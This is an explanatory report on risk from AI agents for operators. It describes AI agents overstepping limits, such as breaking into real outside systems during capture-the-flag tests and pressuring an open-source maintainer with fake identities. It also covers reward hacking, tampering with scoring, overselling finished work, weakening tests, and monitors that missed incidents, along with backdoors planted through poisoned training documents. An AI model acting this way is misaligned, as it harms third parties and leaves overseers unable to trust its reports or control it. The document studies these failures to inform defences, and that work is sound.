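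Another reply is that the risk analysis may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues limit this argument to very low estimates and very high stakes. It gives a company good reason to doubt a calculation that its agents will practically never leak the customer database, but adds almost nothing to an estimate that they break one test in ten.

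Schneier wanted people to calculate probabilities, but this is sometimes impossible. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called maximin. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of two gambles with unknown odds. In the first you receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose the second and give up the chance of an extra $50. Following John Rawls, Gardiner defends maximin when the odds are unknown, the possible gains matter little and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

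Sunstein doubts that real cases often fit, because precautions usually have downsides, and regulators can often put at least rough limits on a probability. Removing every worst case involving AI would also mean losing very large benefits. Sunstein therefore recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what a person gives up by avoiding it. Neither question requires a probability. Moving the backup key would take the software company perhaps an afternoon and would protect something it could hardly replace. Banning agents would avoid more worst cases, but the company would lose everything the agents do for it. This defence of worst-case planning accepts Schneier's complaint about ignored downsides by including them in the decision.

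A related worry is that if tiny probabilities count, someone could rule out almost anything by telling a terrible enough story. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. This reply is weak on its own, since those claims can be wrong, but operators planning for ordinary agent failures can rely on recorded cases instead. The sociologist Lee Clarke takes a more modest position in an interview about the book *Worst Cases*, pointing out that airline passengers know a crash is very unlikely and also know what happens if the plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. Clarke thinks it reasonable to keep both in mind, and *Possibilistic thinking* presents attention to consequences as a complement to probability.

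Clive Robinson, another commenter on Schneier's blog post, suggested looking for unlikely events that share a remedy. Each event may be too unlikely to justify its own precaution, but together they may be likely enough to justify one that covers them all. Operators can defend most of the limits they put on agents with this argument.

### Leaving motives out of the design

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes this approach furthest by making no assumption about the model's motives. It places controls on the actions through which an agent can affect something, such as opening a file, running a command or sending data. A separate piece of software called a reference monitor allows or refuses each request according to a written policy.

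The approach also makes some improvements easy to verify. Unlike retraining a model, shortening the list of permitted actions guarantees that every action that was blocked before stays blocked, as long as the monitor works correctly.

However, a policy can only prohibit what its writers can describe. "Do not open the customer database" is easy to enforce, but "Do not share sensitive data" is much harder because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation. The paper treats translating such intentions into enforceable rules as an unsolved problem. A policy can also fail to block reward hacking, which may involve only permitted actions. All eleven attacks that the paper analyses involve outside adversaries, so its case for covering the model's own misbehaviour rests mainly on the argument that a policy blocks a prohibited action whatever caused it.

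The agent's motives matter again when the company chooses how strong to make the barrier. A simple permission setting will stop an agent from opening the wrong folder by mistake. An agent that searches for a way through will also try the services connected to the sandbox, so the company has to secure those too if it wants to contain the agent.

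## How often AI systems act harmfully, and what good behaviour proves

How strong a barrier a company needs depends partly on how often its agents will try to get past it. The hypothetical software company assumed that one action in 100,000 would be harmful, to keep the arithmetic simple. Measured rates for real agents range from one in 50 coding sessions to one in 69 million test runs. Models differ, but most of this variation comes from what researchers counted as harmful and what total they divided it by, such as sessions or test runs.

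### Ordinary use

Some of the most useful figures on everyday work come from Transluce, a research organisation that also makes software for analysing transcripts (step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did). *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model checked each session for overselling, such as declaring unfinished work done, and for monitor evasion, or weakening tests or reviews without the user's permission. It marked a case as severe only if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

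In the SWE-chat sessions, severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9 per cent of 4,990 and severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of 4,788. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0 per cent of 3,671 and 0.1 per cent of 3,627 respectively. Zhang warns against comparing models on this data, because each handled a different, non-random share of the work. Comparing the two collections calls for the same caution, because their users may have differed in the tasks they set or in how closely they watched their agents.

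If the software company's agents took about 100 actions a session, its million actions would make up 10,000 sessions. About 180 of those would include severe overselling at the SWE-chat rate, or about ten at Transluce's rate. Few of these would be disasters, since a false report of success does much less damage than a leaked database. Still, the company's guess of ten harmful actions a year doesn't look especially pessimistic.

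Anthropic uses a smaller unit, the completion, which is a single output. A long session can contain hundreds. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party digest of the system card (the report a developer usually publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates from Anthropic's monitoring. The model got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. A million completions could therefore include up to 100 evaded restrictions and two unauthorised transfers, plus any the monitoring missed.

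### Under test

Testers choose the situation, so a test can show how a model behaves in that situation but not how often it comes up. According to the same digest, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18 to 25 per cent of coding tests in which the testers had supplied part of the model's output in advance. The older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 40 to 48 per cent. These rates are not estimates for ordinary use, but they help show what happens once an agent has started to act badly.

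In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases. Other tests are designed to produce examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic has published simulated case studies of agents altering records and hiding changes to code, so that developers have something concrete to measure and guard against. These show that such conduct is possible, but they aren't a sample that can be used to estimate how often it happens.

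Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. In the summer of 2026, the company discovered gaps in its own tests.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber security tests for anything similar. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had got into the real systems of outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 30 July 2026).

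All the runs involved were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. The filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products were off, as is normal in such tests.

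In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it instead. It reached several hundred rows of the company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of those systems leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database. An internal research model lost contact with its target, broke into other people's systems, and stopped after it recognised a real company's name. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

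In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which took place in January. Its July search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command it used didn't work. It also got into a stranger's machine and read someone's personal information. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents as serious as these four.

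Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Neither rate is much use for estimating how often Claude breaks into systems, since most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access. An operator would want to know what a model does when it is stuck and could get past the problem by going outside its permitted scope. Anthropic recreated those conditions in a simulation, using an exercise that could only be solved that way, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time.

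### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models. It had told the models that the environment was a simulation, so it thought they had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped without being told to.

By September the company had acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. In the meantime, its researchers had run replays, in which they restarted a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing the evidence it was shown, and recorded what it did next.

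Mythos 5 had the worst results. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in only about 1 per cent of its actions. When given stronger evidence that the internet was real, it acknowledged this possibility in more replays, at one point rising from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it carried on just as often. It gave up its original plan only when it was told outright in a line of text that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

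In one of these experiments, a reminder to stay within the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent if the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. A written instruction at the start of a ten-hour task may well have less effect by the end.

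The internal research model did not reliably repeat its good behaviour either. When restarted from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. Anthropic could not tell whether it would usually have stopped later or might have continued indefinitely. When researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6's eight attempts to give up also suggest that models will use a working exit, which is easy to provide.

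Opus 4.7's behaviour seemed to depend less on whether the target was real than on whether the model had permission. In unedited replays it acted against the real company about 69 per cent of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23 per cent, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

Anthropic attributed this behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no sign of goals beyond the exercise. The models fit the reckless agent of the previous section much better than the saboteur, although Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that its operators would not read the answer (27 per cent against 13).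 The replays are imperfect evidence because they began after some of the misconduct, which may have encouraged more, and because language models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives a partial explanation for such conduct. The company suspected that the cause was training tasks that a model could pass by cheating, or only by cheating. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before that training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking in training can produce this kind of recklessness, but weaker evidence that reward hacking caused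 these incidents. The September investigation found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and their real-world impact minimal. Some came from the company's internal use of Claude, so this sort of conduct isn't confined to hacking exercises. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosure led the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems. Southern's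 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI discovered a problem in its own testing on 28 July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' filters off to see the models' full capabilities. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

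In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because someone was paying attention. Its staff had caught the activity through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise.

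The figures imply that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, included harmful actions, against one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort.

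AISI's set-up contributed too. The exercise was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it seem to the agent that no permitted solution existed. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the task. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this clearly necessary with models trained to behave well. By the time of the disclosure, AISI had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar conduct, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

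In October AISI published the results of replaying the exercise in a simulated copy. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model again often described its targets as simulated people and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

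That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's replays, in which one plain statement that a system was real made the model abandon its original plan. The wording and the setting must matter a good deal, which is a reason not to rely on either result for a different task. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting harmful acts by a model that has just written that nothing around it is real. The two incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing while attacking real systems.

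### Whether newer models are better

In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but 30 per cent is still a high rate for a system that a company might connect to its own network. Both newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real surroundings.

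The improvement was also uneven. When researchers gave Opus 5 the Mythos 5 transcript from the point where Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, Opus 5 declined to continue every time. But Opus 5 almost never declined when given the internal research model's transcript from just before that model began attacking its neighbours, while the much older Opus 4.6 declined in about 85 per cent of replays. Mythos 5.1 did well on all the transcripts. A company choosing between these models would get a different ranking from each test.

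AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, because adding tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But that result also came from a test, and both explanations may be partly right. Operators will see the improvement in ordinary use if it came mostly from training, but they may not if it came mostly from awareness of the test.

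An operator can end up worse off even when a model's average behaviour improves. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* argues that as people give a more capable model more freedom and more important work, its failures can become rarer but much more damaging. If harmful actions became half as common but each did three times the damage, the expected damage would rise by 50%.

### What a clean record proves

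Suppose the software company puts its agents through 10,000 trials and sees no harmful act. If each trial independently has a chance p of producing one, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean trials, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate the company's million actions would include about 300 harmful ones. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that. The company would need about 300,000 clean trials to rule out a rate above the one in 100,000 that it assumed. For the five models with no unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise, 44 runs can't rule out a rate of nearly 7 per cent, even if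 all five were equally safe.

Ten thousand clean sessions of the company's own work would still be strong evidence that its agents do not misbehave at the rates Zhang found in SWE-chat. But the bound holds only if someone would have noticed any harm. If the company's checks catch half of all harmful acts, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. One of its newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

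The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the work. Anthropic had tested its models extensively before release, but it had never given them a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. More runs of the existing tests would not have helped. The software company's trials could also miss the situation in which its agents do harm. Suppose the agents are harmless unless they get stuck with no permitted way forward, which happens once in 100,000 actions, and do harm in 30 per cent of those cases. There is about a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 trials would include no such case. In a normal year the agents would take three harmful actions. If a faulty update locked them out of a service they needed and left 1,000 of them stuck at once, they could take 300 harmful actions in a day.

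A record of good behaviour largely has to be rebuilt for each new version of a model. Mythos 5 was an outlier on the conduct that Anthropic measured after the incidents, and it did worse than some earlier models. The company's checks before release had not shown how badly it could behave.

### Models that recognise a test

People usually worry that a model that recognises a test will behave better than it otherwise would. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases where it treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness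 changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The effect of test recognition on the results matters as much as its frequency. If the model behaved perfectly in the 43 per cent of tests it recognised and normally in the rest, its true rate of misconduct would be about 1.75 times the measured rate, and an operator could allow for that. If it recognised nearly every test for one dangerous kind of misconduct, the measured rate for that kind would be close to zero and the operator could not correct it.

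Safety tests can also understate how well models behave in real use. OpenAI's researchers compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they handled comparable situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The models may have been failing partly because they guessed wrongly what the testers wanted.

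Test awareness seems especially likely to distort hacking exercises, because a model that treats its surroundings as a game may attack when it otherwise wouldn't. Since test awareness might make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, operators can't apply a standard correction. A better approach is to make tests as realistic as possible and then compare the results with transcripts of real work, as OpenAI has begun to do.

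### How a developer argues that risk is low

No feasible number of clean trials can rule out a rare catastrophe, so developers who want to call a model safe have to combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic argued in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The evidence included audits by an automated tester, an evaluation by Apollo Research, and classifiers that searched the models' reasoning for signs of deception.

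An argument of this kind has to support at least one of two claims: that the model has no tendency to do serious harm, or that it could not do much harm before someone noticed and stopped it. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a model that hid its tendencies from testers might also hide its actions from monitors. The 2026 incidents weakened both claims. Tests before release had missed how reckless Mythos 5 could be, and for months nobody noticed break-ins that were recorded in Anthropic's own transcripts. Anthropic could fairly reply that its public products have filters that would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that it has since added monitors that can stop a run in progress.

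The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. The pilot report left out harm that people deliberately cause with a model's help, as well as milder faults such as reward hacking on coding tests. An agent that wiped one customer's database would probably not count as a catastrophe in this sense. A developer can therefore be right that the risk of sabotage is low even if its agents mislead users in one session out of fifty.

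Anthropic updated its assessment for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in August it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". An operator can take the change as a sign that Anthropic has become less confident, but can't convert either rating into a number of incidents a year.

Outsiders have mostly disputed how much to rely on testing before release. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by Anthropic's own account, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The institute, a think tank, accepts that testing before release is necessary but wants developers to rely mainly on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated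 decisions about whether to keep a model running. An operator can do most of this with its own agents, whether or not it trusts the developer's report.

Most of the evidence about Claude's conduct still comes from Anthropic, which sells it. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate the four break-ins, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts beyond those of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI also intends to have METR review its own case.

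## Distrusting the model and distrusting its vendor

An operator that reads Anthropic's account of its own break-ins has to decide how far to trust Anthropic and, separately, how far to trust Claude. Distrusting the vendor means doubting whether the company is honest, competent, secure and free of hostile influence. Distrusting the model means doubting what the system may do even if the company is all of these.

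Suppose the hypothetical software company learns that its vendor has kept copies of its code for longer than the contract allows. This could happen even if the agents behaved perfectly, and the sandbox wouldn't have prevented it, because the agents sent code to the vendor's servers whenever they worked on it. An agent could also delete a test system even if the vendor had been scrupulous throughout.

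### Four combinations

PocketOS gave its coding agent written rules but had no working barrier between the agent and the live storage, so it was in effect trusting both its vendors to have built a good product and the model to behave well. A company that sets no limit on a model trusts it in this way, even if nobody decided to.

Anthropic is a clear example of trusting the vendor, in this case itself, but not the model. In late 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes an email in which Amodei based the company's proposed limits on the models' "capabilities, edge cases,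 and failure modes". AI developers also take precautions against their own models when they run them in-house, though they presumably don't suspect themselves of sabotage.

The department took nearly the opposite view. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with Anthropic. Three days later he ordered the department to label the company a risk to national security. Government lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This concession falls well short of trusting the model, but it means that the department objected specifically to the vendor.

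The chairmen of two US House committees distrusted both Chinese models and their developers. In a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they warned that the developers increasingly "answer to Beijing" and that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

### The defence department and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms of use had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department did not treat those terms as a security problem until it tried to have them removed. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth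 announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk".

The law that Hegseth cited concerns vendors. The district court in California explained that it deals with adversaries who sabotage a national security system, for example by deliberately building harmful functions into it. The law would not obviously cover a model that did damage by mistake, with no adversary behind it.

At first the department feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. Someone who knows how the system is installed can check whether this is possible. The court found that all the evidence showed that once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The installed model doesn't change by itself either. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and supply it as a replacement.

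Within weeks the government had a different fear, that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, which is harder to rule out. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them like hardware. But the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and the government did not explain in its record why that testing would fail. It also did not discuss milder measures there, though the law required Hegseth to consider them. One such measure would have been to keep running a version that had already passed.

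In August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for expecting sabotage. The judge observed that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. Emil Michael, the official who had both negotiated with Anthropic and written the risk assessment, insisted afterwards that the label still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

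A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a separate case about a parallel designation under a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the judges split 2–1. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to make it refuse national security work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because of how the court has treated similar rulings since 2018.

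Both rulings mainly concern the vendor, but the argument in Washington sometimes mixed the two kinds of distrust. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were together enough to justify the label. Unpredictability is a sound reason for caution, but it applies equally to the suppliers that would replace Anthropic, so it shouldn't strengthen a charge against one company.

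An earlier incident shows that people can interpret the same refusals differently depending on which kind of distrust they start from. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, whose safeguards did not suit its work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC suspected malice, but government lawyers later cited the refusals repeatedly in their case against the company.

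Meanwhile, another part of the defence department, the NSA, had apparently kept using Anthropic's technology. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources as saying that the agency was using Claude Mythos Preview. One of them said its use was spreading within the department. Reuters, in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), could not immediately verify the story. If the story is right, some officials thought the model too useful to give up while others were telling a court that its maker was dangerous, which may simply reflect disagreement between them.

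Axios could not find out what the NSA was doing with Mythos Preview, but other organisations with early access mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. A buyer using it this way needs to trust the vendor much more if the vendor can see the results, because they amount to a list of ways to break into the buyer's systems.

### The House report on Chinese models

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The two House committees spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They asked for documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among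 the uses.

Most of the report expresses distrust of the vendors and of the Chinese government behind them, as does the title of the press release, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They expect the same dependence to develop again. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

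The chairmen also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models by collecting their outputs through fraudulent accounts. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies had made a similar charge in September against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. If true, this is good evidence of how those companies treat other people's terms of service, but it helps little in predicting what their models will do on an American company's servers.

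Airbnb's use of Chinese models shows how an operator can reduce vendor risk. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the company runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. The committees accept that hosting the models in the US substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

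A developer with no connection to Airbnb's servers cannot read the messages, change the model or switch it off. If Beijing restricted exports, Airbnb would still have its copy, though it might get no more updates. In these respects a downloaded model creates less dependence than Huawei's equipment did.

Hosting the model does not change how it behaves. The weights retain whatever Alibaba's training put into them, including faults that Alibaba may not know about, and Airbnb has no contract that entitles it to a warning or a repair. An agent running on a downloaded model could still delete records or, if the operator gave it internet access, send them anywhere. The operator has to provide its own limits and monitoring. The model may also fail to refuse harmful requests, because anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from a published model, according to the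 House Homeland Security Committee.

The committee is probably right that ordinary tests can miss important behaviour in Chinese models. Such tests also missed important behaviour in Claude Mythos 5, so this argument supports limits on agents regardless of who made the model. Treating Chinese models differently on these grounds would require evidence that they behave worse or that their developers are more likely to have planted hidden behaviour. A commentary in Just Security argues for testing first, including for hidden behaviour, and basing any standards on the results.

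The chairmen also point out that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. A customer may then be relying on a developer it has never heard of. This applies to American models too.

### Why the remedies differ

A buyer who distrusts a vendor can use contracts, audits, rules about data or a change of supplier. These work because a company can lose money, customers or a lawsuit. A buyer whose contract rules out data deletion by an agent can claim against the vendor if the agent deletes data anyway, but the contract has no effect on the agent.

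Anthropic's restrictions on the department had the same weakness. The ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons was only a contract term. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model, so it might never have learned of a breach.

Limiting an agent's access and having a way to stop it help if the model acts harmfully, but they do little about a vendor that mishandles the data it receives. Some measures help with both. When the software company gives its agents fictional customer records, the agents can't leak the real ones and the vendor never receives them.

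Changing supplier is slow and may not reduce the risk from the model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. MeriTalk reported that the defence department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic by June 2026 and had until 29 September to finish. The government conceded that the department was replacing one black box with others that were no safer. Each replacement would need its own tests. Pistillo and colleagues argue that approval at purchase is not enough, so those tests would also need repeating.

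The incidents of 2026 also make it hard to find a supplier whose models have a clean record. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, notes that similar disclosures about models from Meta and Google followed those by OpenAI and Anthropic. Security executives told Alspach that businesses could no longer assume a vendor's safeguards would meet their needs. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security pointed out that every organisation tolerates a different amount of risk, so even a conscientious vendor can't set the right limits for all of them. These executives sell help with this problem, and Alspach acknowledges that the tests behind many of the incidents differed greatly from ordinary business use. Wieczorek's point still holds, because only the operator knows what its agents can access.

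The leaders and experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues also treated the two as separate tasks. They ranked better permissions for agents third in importance and ways of auditing AI companies and their systems seventh.

### Where the two kinds of distrust meet

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular input. If the vendor planted it, the model's misconduct is also the vendor's. But an honest vendor can also ship a model with a backdoor. A commentary in War on the Rocks cites research by Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which anyone can publish, so the vendor's security matters as much as its honesty.

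Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that turns up by chance in one of every ten million inputs. Ten thousand test inputs drawn from normal work would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, while an attacker who knows the phrase can use it at any time. Limits on access help because they work even if nobody finds the trigger. A model with no route to the customer database can't leak it, whatever phrase it reads. The limits help less if the backdoor makes a coding agent write subtly insecure code, because the agent has to be allowed to write code.

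Even when a fault is innocent, the vendor usually learns of it before its customers do and may lose sales by reporting it. Vendors sometimes disclose problems anyway. Anthropic published its models' break-ins, and in August it also published a less favourable risk rating. Buyers can strengthen the incentive to stay silent by avoiding whichever company has disclosed the most incidents, and they may end up choosing one that looked less carefully. A vendor that reports no incidents should be able to describe how it searched for them and how many records it covered.

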